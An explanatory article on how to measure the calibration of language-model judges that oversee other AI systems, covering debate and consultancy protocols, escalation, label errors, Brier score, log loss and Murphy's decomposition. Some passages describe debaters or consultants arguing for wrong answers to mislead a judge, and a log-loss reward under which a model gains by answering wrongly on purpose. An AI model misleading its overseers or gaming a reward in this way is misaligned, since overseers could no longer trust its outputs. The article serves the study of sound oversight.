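# How to measure the calibration of language model judges that oversee other AI systems

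## What does a judge do in AI oversight, and what does it mean for it to be calibrated?

In AI oversight, a judge is a model or person that assesses another model's answer, or the arguments for and against that answer, and gives a verdict, a probability, or both. Developers now use language models for much of this work, and their judgments serve as rewards in training, determine which outputs a system accepts, and trigger human review. A judge is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the answers to which it gives a 0.8 probability of being correct, about 80% are correct.

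The most obvious reason to use language models as judges is that human raters, though they apply nuanced criteria, cannot keep up with the number of outputs, as Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. Older automatic measures count the overlap between an answer and a reference text, but an open-ended answer often has no single reference. A language model can work from a written rubric and switch tasks when the rubric changes. In tests by Li, Miao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments, and this cost recurs with every new version of the model under test. Judges are also used in training. Maths and code have automatic checks that can supply a reward, but many other tasks do not, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies judges as a substitute for those checks.

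Some outputs are also too difficult for the people who would have to check them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, while Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) addresses a more everyday case, in which a user describes a program in plain language, lets a model write it, and cannot reliably verify the result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires.

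### Debate and consultancy

Debate is one way to help a judge that knows less than the model it reviews. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and can point out flaws in each other's arguments, and the judge reads the exchange and decides. The protocol depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, so that the side with the correct answer tends to win. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with people as debaters and also with a model in that role. The debaters had read a short story and argued over a question about it. The judge was always a person who had not read the story. The judge gave a probability after each round and chose when to end the debate.

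In consultancy, a single expert argues unopposed for one answer, and the judge can ask questions. Michael and colleagues assigned the expert the wrong answer half of the time. They meant this to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training models on people's ratings. In that worst case, raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, so they reward whatever sounds true. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges, most of them weaker than the models they judged. They added "open" versions, in which the consultant or one of the debaters defends the answer it would have chosen on its own. These test whether a mistaken model can persuade the judge of its wrong answer.

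### Uses of a judge's output

Picking an answer is a judge's least demanding task. A system generates several candidates, the judge compares them, and the system keeps the winner. The system needs only a verdict, such as "A is better than B", so the result is the same whether the judge's confidence is 55% or 99%.

A training reward needs more than that, but it doesn't have to be a probability. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Three answers scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 therefore produce the same update as three scored 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, because only the order and relative spacing of the scores affect the update. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge adds no ranking information when it gives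 every answer in the group the same score.

Coarse verdicts come close to that extreme because they produce ties. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties between answers in all eight settings, and training with them produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though they were not consistently more accurate.

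Probabilities can still improve a reward. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single rating a judge prints with the average of the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the token probability the judge assigns to each. It then weights each judge by 1/(1 + variance), so a judge that puts all its probability on 4 gets a weight of 1, while one split evenly between 2 and 4 gets 0.5. Combined with a rule that drops answers on which two judges strongly disagree, this method trained a better medical model than any single judge did (0.364 against 0.339 on HealthBench, a test of health advice). However, the formula gives more weight to confident judges without checking whether their confidence is justified.

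The exact value of a judge's probability matters when it is used to accept or reject an answer. A verdict without a probability gives every user the same cut-off. With a probability, a user who will not take more than a 10% risk on any one answer can set the decision threshold at 0.9, but this works only if answers given a probability of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes how, after a change of task, a judge can still rank answers correctly while its probabilities become unusable.

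The remaining use is escalation, in which a cheap judge decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Li and colleagues tested this on 4,850 benchmark items with JEV, a commercial service that returns label probabilities and no text. JEV and GPT-6 were almost equally accurate (94.7% and 94.4%) on the 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9. GPT-6 was more accurate on the other 1,106 (75.0% to JEV's 67.7%), so it was worth paying for GPT-6 on those items.

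How much escalation saves depends heavily on the first judge. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small model had to escalate 80% of the items in one benchmark to come within a point of the stronger judge's accuracy, while a later version of JEV came equally close by escalating 10%. Some escalation rules work without calibrated probabilities. For example, sending the least confident fifth of cases to a person only requires ranking the cases by confidence. But to promise a certain error rate among the accepted cases, the developer needs either calibrated probabilities or a set of labelled cases for setting the threshold.

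### Calibration

Suppose a judge has assessed 400 answers, and someone later establishes which of them were correct. The numbers here are invented.

| Judge's probability that the answer is correct | Answers | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 85 | 85% |

The judge is calibrated in every group except the last, where 95 answers should have been correct but only 85 were. No single case could have shown this. If a judge gives an answer a 0.8 probability of being correct and the answer is wrong, the judge may still be calibrated, because a fifth of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be wrong.

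A reliability diagram shows the same table as a graph. The horizontal axis is the average probability in each group (or "bin"), and the vertical axis is the share that turned out correct. A perfectly calibrated judge's points all fall on the diagonal. Three of the four points above would fall on it, and the fourth would be ten percentage points below. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives the usual reading, in which points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, here 0.025.

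That reading assumes the horizontal axis shows the judge's confidence in its own verdict. When the axis shows the probability that the answer is correct, as in the table, the reading reverses below 0.5. If a judge gives each answer in a set a 0.1 probability of being correct and 30% of them are correct, the point lies above the diagonal even though the judge was too confident that the answers were wrong.

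The number of cases behind each point also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) leaves out bins with fewer than 10 cases, but even 10 is few, because if the true rate is 80%, the standard error of the observed share is about 13 percentage points. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) prints the share of cases on each bar, so readers can see whether a judge has put nearly all of them into one bin.

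Calibration differs from accuracy, which counts correct verdicts and ignores how sure the judge was of them. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges with extra training for the task and judges without it differed in accuracy but were about equally well calibrated. The two measures are easy to confuse on easy material, where a judge that is nearly always certain looks calibrated because it is nearly always right. One of their judges, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for judging, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for its stated confidence on RewardBench, a fairly easy benchmark, but 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. Afrin and Shihab make the general point that calibration depends on both the judge and the distribution of cases.

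Calibration is also different from the ability to rank cases, which means giving correct answers higher probabilities than incorrect ones. A judge that gave 0.52 to every correct answer and 0.51 to every incorrect one would rank perfectly but be badly calibrated, because all the answers it gave 0.52 would be correct and none of those it gave 0.51 would be. If half the answers in a set are correct, a judge that gives 0.5 to all of them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that applying a strictly increasing function to a judge's probabilities leaves AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, unchanged. Squaring, for example, changes 0.9 to 0.81 and 0.5 to 0.25 but preserves their order, so good ranking is not evidence of good calibration.

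In this literature, "calibrating a judge" often has another meaning, which is adjusting the judge's scores to match people's preferences. *Thomson* (2026), on training a frontier model, describes reward functions "calibrated against" the preferences of subject-matter experts. If a judge's ratings run two points above the human ones, calibrating it in this sense means lowering them, without checking how often an answer rated 8 is correct. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) falls between these two meanings. It deals with confidence, but its "calibration dataset" consists of human preference labels, so the confidence concerns agreement with people rather than truth.

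### Where the right answers come from

Someone has to know which answers are correct to fill in the last two columns of the table, but oversight matters most where nobody does. Researchers therefore use questions for which they have the answers and the judge does not. Bowman and colleagues built on an earlier proposal called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model that has more knowledge than they do, without consulting experts. Experts only score the result at the end. In practice, existing labels usually replace the experts. Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, and Kenton and colleagues scored their model judges against the labels of nine datasets.

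Those labels are often wrong. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters how sound each official answer was, and estimated from the replies that an ideal judge would reach about 92.5% accuracy. The problem has been much worse in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had specialists review answers marked wrong on six benchmarks. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the reviewers traced 148 of 152 apparent errors to a faulty question, answer key or grader, and the other four to the model. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

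Random label errors distort measured calibration most when the judge's probabilities are near 0 or 1. Suppose 98% of a group of answers are correct, the judge gives each answer a 0.98 probability of being correct, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The measured share correct is then 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 93%, so a perfectly calibrated judge looks overconfident by about five points. If half the answers are correct and the judge gives each 0.5, the label errors cancel out and the measured share stays at 50%.

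Label errors can reverse a comparison between judges. On HaluEval, a benchmark for judging whether an answer fits the evidence supplied, Li and colleagues found that JEV had a better Brier score than GPT-6 (0.196 against 0.213, where lower is better). On a sample of 240 answers with labels corrected by hand, GPT-6 had the better score, 0.032 against 0.062.

Even with clean labels, the gap between judge and expert would still be artificial. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study lacked access to a text, and it is unclear how far the results apply to judges who lack knowledge or reasoning skill. Every calibration figure for a judge comes from questions that somebody could already answer. Because calibration is a property of a distribution of cases, it may not hold for questions that nobody can answer. Afrin and Shihab prove a version of this. Without assumptions about how correctness relates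 to the inputs and scores in a new domain, no method that has labels only from the old domain can guarantee calibration in the new one. Two new domains can look identical without labels and yet differ so much that any method has a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one of them.

Partial information about the correct answers may help when there is no full answer key. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists who cannot name the right answer but can rule out a wrong one in their own field. It uses these labels to derive an unbiased estimate of how well a system performs. The method still requires specialists who can rule out an answer.

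## What do accuracy, the Brier score and log loss each reward?

With labelled answers in hand, a researcher still has to decide how to score a judge's probabilities against the labels. Write p for the judge's probability that an answer is correct, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For a single answer:

- accuracy is 1 if p is on the right side of 0.5 (above it when y = 1, below it when y = 0) and 0 otherwise;
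- the Brier score is (p − y)²;
- log loss is −ln p when y = 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y = 0.

Each measure is an average over all the answers. Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for the Brier score and log loss. Those two depend only on the probability the judge gave to the true outcome, so a judge that gives a correct answer a 0.8 chance of being correct gets the same score as one that gives an incorrect answer a 0.2 chance.

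| Probability given to the true outcome | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.609 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.605 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

### Four judges on the same 100 answers

Suppose 50 of 100 answers are correct, and four judges assess all 100. Judge E's confidence is extreme, R's is reserved, G's is graded and C's is constant.

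| Judge | Probabilities given | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.99 on 50 answers (40 correct), 0.01 on 50 (10 correct) | 80% | 0.196 | 0.929 |
| R | 0.8 on 50 (40 correct), 0.2 on 50 (10 correct) | 80% | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| G | 0.95 on 20 (19 correct), 0.7 on 30 (21), 0.3 on 30 (9), 0.05 on 20 (1) | 80% | 0.145 | 0.446 |
| C | 0.5 on all 100 (50 correct) | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |

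R, G and C are all calibrated. E sorts the answers into the same two groups as R but gives 0.99 where 0.8 would be right.

E, R and G have the same accuracy. G scores best on both the Brier score and log loss because it also separates its more reliable verdicts from its less reliable ones, a property called resolution. R comes second on both. The two scores differ on E, which is better than C by the Brier score but by log loss is worse than a judge with no information.

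### Proper scoring rules

Training or selecting a judge on a score favours outputs that improve that score, so the score should be best when the judge reports the probability it believes. Such a score is called *proper*, and it is *strictly proper* if every other report scores worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to 1968 and the idea to at least 1952.

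The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the judge believes that an answer is correct with probability q but reports p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when p = q.

For log loss, the expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p)),

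which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The minimum is again at p = q. This argument needs p to lie strictly between 0 and 1, a restriction that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states in its version of the proof, because the loss can be infinite at the ends.

Accuracy fails the strict test. If q is 0.8, the judge's expected accuracy is 0.8 whether it reports 0.8, 0.51, 0.99 or 1. Misreporting its belief never raises the judge's expected accuracy, but doesn't lower it either if the reported number is on the same side of 0.5. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) therefore classes accuracy as proper but not strictly proper. A developer who selects judges on accuracy has no reason to choose R over E.

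Some natural-looking scores are worse than that, such as rewarding a judge with the probability it gave to the true outcome, so that 0.8 on a correct answer earns 0.8 points. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that this rule is improper. A judge that believes an answer has a 0.8 chance of being correct expects 0.68 points for reporting 0.8 and 0.80 for reporting 1, so it gets its best expected score by exaggerating its confidence. In the example, E would come first with an average of 0.794, ahead of G with 0.710 and R with 0.680.

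### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy measures the total harm from the judge's mistakes if the system accepts every answer scored above 0.5 and accepting a bad answer does as much harm as rejecting a good one. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, call this an unrealistic special case. Accuracy is still the usual choice. They had a language model classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and at the two outside healthcare, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy. Fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

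Accuracy also needs a convention for a probability of exactly 0.5. Dimitriadis and colleagues give half credit, which is why C scores 50%. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) describes three other conventions. Counting every tie as correct would give C an accuracy of 100%, and counting every tie as incorrect would give it 0%. Breaking every tie in the same direction also gives 50% here, but only because the classes are balanced.

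Ties at 0.5 are common in some judge data. Afrin and Shihab record any reply they cannot parse as 0.5, and one of their judges gave such replies up to 21% of the time. Their decision test accepts answers at 0.5 or above, so it counts these replies as acceptances. They report that dropping them would not change their conclusions.

With two possible outcomes, a right verdict always gets a better Brier score and log loss than a wrong one, because the dividing line for both is a probability of 0.5 on the truth. This stops being true when the judge has a third option, such as "tie" in a comparison of two answers. Ahmadian cites a case with three options in which a forecast that favours the right one has a Brier score of 0.653, while a near-tie that just favours a wrong one has a better score of 0.520. (These use the version of the score that sums over all the options, so they are not comparable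 with the figures above.)

### Why the Brier score and log loss disagree about E

On any single answer, the Brier score and log loss rank judges in the same order, since both improve as the probability given to the truth rises. Their rankings can differ when the scores are averaged over many answers. Each of E's 20 errors has a Brier score of 0.98, about four times C's score on every answer, and a log loss of 4.6, more than six times C's.

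A judge that puts 0.99 on all its verdicts beats C on the Brier score if it is wrong less than about 25% of the time, but on log loss only if it is wrong less than about 15% of the time. E is wrong 20% of the time, so it beats C on the Brier score but does worse on log loss.

Such reversals are the exception. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) ranked 1,030 Stanford students, who had assigned probabilities to the options in a multiple-choice exam, by their total scores under the logarithmic rule and the quadratic rule (the Brier score reversed so that higher is better). The two rankings had a correlation of 0.991. But the exam was graded by the logarithmic rule, which gave the students a reason to avoid probabilities near zero. That incentive is absent when a language model is simply asked for a number.

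Log loss also penalises overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, while the Brier score penalises both equally. When the true rate is 0.8, reporting 0.9 or 0.7 adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. Reporting 0.9 adds 0.044 to the expected log loss, but reporting 0.7 adds only 0.026. More generally, *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds that log loss favours the more cautious of two forecasts that are equally far from the truth.

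The scores also differ in how they weight decision thresholds. Every proper score is a weighted average of the loss from mistakes at all thresholds between 0 and 1, a known result that Dimitriadis and colleagues set out. Accuracy puts all the weight on 0.5, and the Brier score weights every threshold equally. Log loss weights a threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), so 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as 0.5. E and R lead to identical decisions at every threshold between 0.2 and 0.8. Their scores differ only because of users whose thresholds fall outside that range, and log loss gives those users far more weight than the Brier score does.

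### Clipping

If a judge gives a probability of 0 to something that turns out to be true, its log loss for that case is infinite, and so is its average log loss, however many other cases it judges. This happened in a comparison of solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues discuss. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its log loss was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587.

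Researchers avoid this by clipping, which means replacing probabilities below some floor with the floor, and those above one minus the floor with that value. The floor then sets the price of a confident mistake. Suppose E had given 1 and 0 instead of 0.99 and 0.01:

| Floor | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.640 | 0.183 |
| 0.01 | 0.929 | 0.196 |
| 0.001 | 1.382 | 0.200 |
| 0.000001 | 2.763 | 0.200 |
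| none | infinite | 0.200 |

C has a log loss of 0.693 at every floor. This version of E therefore looks better than C with a floor of 0.05 and far worse with a floor of one in a million, although neither judge has changed. Their ranking switches at a floor of about 0.036. With a floor of 0.01, clipping also gives every report from 0 to 0.01 the same score, so the score is no longer strictly proper in that range.

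Afrin and Shihab set their floor at one in a million before they saw the results, so they couldn't have chosen it to suit a conclusion. Their results show how much the floor matters. They tested temperature scaling, a recalibration map that usually pulls extreme probabilities towards 0.5, on 448 pairings of a judge with an old and a new task. It lowered the average Brier score by 0.147 and the average log loss by 3.87, which is more than five times C's log loss. The judges' average log loss must have been at least 3.87 before scaling, which is possible only if they often put nearly all their probability on the wrong outcome.

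The choice of score can change which adjustment looks better. Afrin and Shihab also tried Platt scaling, a slightly more flexible map, and fitted it either to labels from the old task or to 16 labels from the new one. The new labels improved the Brier score more (by 0.136 against 0.052), but the old labels improved log loss more (by 2.56 against 2.32). The confidence intervals overlap, so neither ordering is certain.

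E could improve its log loss by giving unreadable replies. Each one is recorded as 0.5, which gives a log loss of 0.693, whereas E's readable replies average 0.929.

### Should a confident mistake cost so much?

The best argument for log loss in oversight concerns judges that are nearly always right. Suppose 990 of 1,000 answers are correct, and two judges cannot tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. One gives every answer a 0.99 probability of being correct. The other gives every answer 0.9999, which understates the risk of error a hundredfold. Their Brier scores are 0.00990 and 0.01000, a difference of only 1%. Their log losses are 0.056 and 0.092, so the overconfident judge is 65% worse. A developer who will accept no more than one bad answer in 1,000 would send all of the first judge's answers for review but accept all of the second's without review, including the ten wrong ones.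 *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends the logarithmic rule for this kind of case, where the user needs to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

There is also a statistical argument for log loss. Total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to the whole set of outcomes. C assigned the actual outcomes about 18 billion times the probability that E did. Bickel points out that the logarithmic rule is the only one consistent with using such ratios, known as Bayes factors, to decide how much weight to give each forecaster. However, the ratio uses E's stated probabilities without correcting them. E's two groups contain information about which answers are correct, which C does not provide, and anyone who learned to read E's 0.99 as 0.8 would have judge R.

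With two outcomes, the Brier score, like log loss, depends only on the probability given to what actually happened, since the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, defends the logarithmic rule partly because it has this property, but that gives little reason to prefer it here.

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, showed that four desirable properties single out the quadratic (Brier) rule. One is symmetry, which means that reporting 0.99 when the true probability is 0.8 should add the same expected loss as reporting 0.8 when it is 0.99. The Brier score adds 0.036 in both cases, while log loss adds 0.429 in the first and 0.181 in the second. Selten objected that log loss treats giving zero probability to something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin". For an overseer,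 though, the asymmetry may be welcome, because an overconfident judge lets bad answers through without review, while an underconfident one mostly wastes reviewers' time.

Label errors distort log loss more than the Brier score. Suppose a judge is right about every answer and gives each verdict a probability of 0.999999, but 2% of the labels are wrong. Its log loss is 0.276. A judge that gives the same verdicts a probability of 0.95 has a log loss of 0.110, less than half as high, because of the wrong labels. Their Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.0200 and 0.0205. Many answer keys have error rates above 2%, so a high log loss is a reason to check the few cases with the highest loss by hand before concluding that the judge is at fault.

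Log loss has another problem when the score is used as a training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence. The reward was one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. If an answer has probability q of being correct and the model reports q as its confidence, it earns q² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. This guarantee fails with log loss. An answer with an even chance of being correct earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

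That result matters more for the models under review than for the judge. If a judge has only two possible verdicts and reports its confidence accurately, its expected log loss is the same whichever it picks, because a verdict with a 90% chance of being right is exactly as uncertain as the opposite verdict with a 10% chance. The only difference in expected score then comes from the point for a correct verdict, so the more likely verdict always has the higher expected score.

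A developer has options besides the standard Brier score and log loss. Flores and colleagues derive versions of both that average only over thresholds users might plausibly apply, such as 0.8 to 0.99. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, score agents with a family of rules that weights a threshold t by t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1). Setting α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, up to scale, and log loss is the limit as both approach 0. They also report results for α = 2 and β = 4, which makes the worst penalty for doubting a success twice the worst penalty for trusting a failure. An overseer would probably want the reverse, α = 4 and β = 2, which makes the worst penalty for trusting a failure twice as large as the worst penalty for doubting a success and still keeps every penalty finite.

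### The mix of correct and incorrect answers

When most answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything can have higher accuracy than one that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. The example doesn't show this because it has equal numbers of each. R accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones. If 90 of the 100 answers were correct and those rates stayed the same, R's accuracy would still be 80%, while a judge that accepts everything would have an accuracy of 90%.

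Many judges return only a verdict, so a proper score is not available for them. The usual remedy is macro-F1. The F1 score for a class is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

where a hit is a member of the class that the judge puts in it, a false alarm is an outsider that the judge puts in it, and a miss is a member that the judge leaves out. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". A judge that never rejects anything has an F1 of zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 can never exceed 0.5.

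| | R, 50 correct | Accept everything, 50 correct | R, 90 correct | Accept everything, 90 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses macro-F1 for this reason. The stronger models in its experiments could solve about 60% to 74% of the problems alone, so a judge that accepted every answer would have had respectable accuracy. Judges in consultancy also tend to agree with the model arguing its case, and accuracy would have rewarded that tendency.

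Macro-F1 still depends on the mix. In the table, R's macro-F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.66 even though R judges no differently. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy instead, the average of the share of correct answers the judge accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. The paper simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, where the right choice was the judge that best ranked five models by their rate of rule violations. Balanced accuracy picked that judge 75.2% of the time, macro-F1 70.7% and accuracy 67.5%.

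That advantage depends on what the judge is for. In one real case from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught about 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses, while judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75), and B scores higher on macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68). Collot and colleagues call A the better judge because they want to compare violation rates between models. A team whose reviewers have to read every flagged response might reasonably prefer B. Neither metric accounts for which mistake is worse. Elasky and colleagues argue that in training, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

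The Brier score and log loss depend on the mix as well. When 90 of the 100 answers are correct, a judge that gives 0.9 to everything has a Brier score of 0.090 and a log loss of 0.325. R still has 0.160 and 0.500. It accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as before, but its probabilities no longer fit, because 97% of the answers it gives 0.8 are now correct. A Brier score of 0.16 is therefore good on one set of answers and poor on another, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same cases. A common fix is a skill score. For the Brier score, this is one minus the judge's score divided by the score of a forecast that always gives the overall rate of correct answers. R's skill is 0.36 with 50 correct answers and −0.78 with 90. Skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are based on a proper score,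 so they are better suited to reporting results than to training a judge.

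## What do reliability and resolution reveal that a single score hides?

Judge R has a Brier score of 0.160 both when 50 of the 100 answers are correct and when 90 are, although its probabilities fit the first set exactly and the second set badly. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) split the Brier score into three parts that explain the difference. Reliability measures miscalibration, resolution measures how well the judge separates answers with different chances of being correct, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct answers.

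### Murphy's decomposition

We group the N answers by the probability the judge gave them. Group k has n_k answers, each given probability p_k, and a share s_k of them were correct. The overall share of correct answers is s.

Within one group, the judge's error on an answer splits in two:

p_k − y = (p_k − s_k) + (s_k − y).

Squaring this gives (p_k − s_k)² + 2(p_k − s_k)(s_k − y) + (s_k − y)². Over the whole group y averages s_k, so the middle term averages zero. The last term averages s_k(1 − s_k), the variance of a quantity that is 1 with frequency s_k and 0 otherwise. The group's Brier score is therefore

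(p_k − s_k)² + s_k(1 − s_k).

Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, gives the reliability term plus the variance left inside the groups. The total variance of the outcomes, s(1 − s), equals the variance inside the groups plus the variance between them. The variance inside the groups is therefore s(1 − s) minus the variance between them, and the result is

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

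where

- reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − s_k)²;
- resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(s_k − s)²;
- uncertainty = s(1 − s).

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) takes the same two steps and credits the first to Sanders. It uses "sharpness" for the variance left within the groups. Other authors use that word for resolution, so readers may need to check which meaning a paper uses.

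| Judge | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (extreme) | 0.0361 | 0.090 | 0.25 | 0.196 |
| R (reserved) | 0 | 0.090 | 0.25 | 0.160 |
| G (graded) | 0 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.145 |
| C (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| R, with 90 correct | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.09 | 0.160 |

The last row shows why R's two scores are identical. With 90 correct answers, the task has much less uncertainty, which should make a low Brier score easy to get. But R's probabilities are now far too low, and its two groups differ less in their share of correct answers.

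C is perfectly calibrated but useless, because a user who had only its output would have to accept all the answers or reject them all. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that this is the only kind of forecast that is calibrated and has no resolution. Without resolution, every group has the same share correct, so a calibrated judge must give that share every time.

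E and R have the same resolution because they sort the answers into the same two groups. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert uses recalibration to give a shorter derivation of Murphy's result. Reliability is the judge's Brier score minus the score it would have after recalibration. Resolution is the score of a constant forecast at the base rate minus the recalibrated score. For E, the recalibrated judge is R and the constant forecast is C, so reliability is 0.196 − 0.160 and resolution is 0.250 − 0.160.

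Zhu and Ebert conclude that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. E has a Brier score of 0.196, while a calibrated judge with a resolution of 0.06 has a score of 0.190. A developer might pick the second judge for its lower score, but E is the better choice if there are enough labelled answers to recalibrate it.

The total can also mislead developers during training. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked both parts of the log loss while training an image classifier. Miscalibration and the loss that remains after ideal recalibration reached their lowest points at different times, so the version with the lowest total loss was not the best on either. They got a lower loss on new images by choosing the version with the lowest loss after temperature scaling and then applying that scaling. Their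 results on small tabular datasets were noisier, and none of the models was a judge. Even so, a developer who stops training a judge when its total loss starts to rise could stop while its resolution is still improving.

The total Brier score alone sometimes gives a useful lower bound on reliability. Uncertainty can't exceed 0.25 and resolution can't be negative, so reliability is at least the Brier score minus 0.25. Afrin and Shihab report an average Brier score of 0.414 for their judges before recalibration. Average reliability was therefore at least 0.164, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 40 percentage points between the stated probability and the observed frequency.

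### The same split for log loss

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits in the same way. For log loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces the squared distance. Between a share s_k and a probability p_k it is

D(s_k, p_k) = s_k ln(s_k/p_k) + (1 − s_k) ln((1 − s_k)/(1 − p_k)),

the extra log loss from reporting p_k when the true rate is s_k. Log loss then equals

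Σ (n_k/N) D(s_k, p_k) − Σ (n_k/N) D(s_k, s) + H(s),

where H(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) is the entropy of the outcomes. The middle sum is the mutual information between the judge's output and correctness, or how much the output reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. Weijs and colleagues set out this version in *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition*, partly to encourage meteorologists to use the logarithmic score.

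| Judge | Divergence (reliability) | Mutual information (resolution) | Entropy (uncertainty) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.429 | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.929 |
| R | 0 | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
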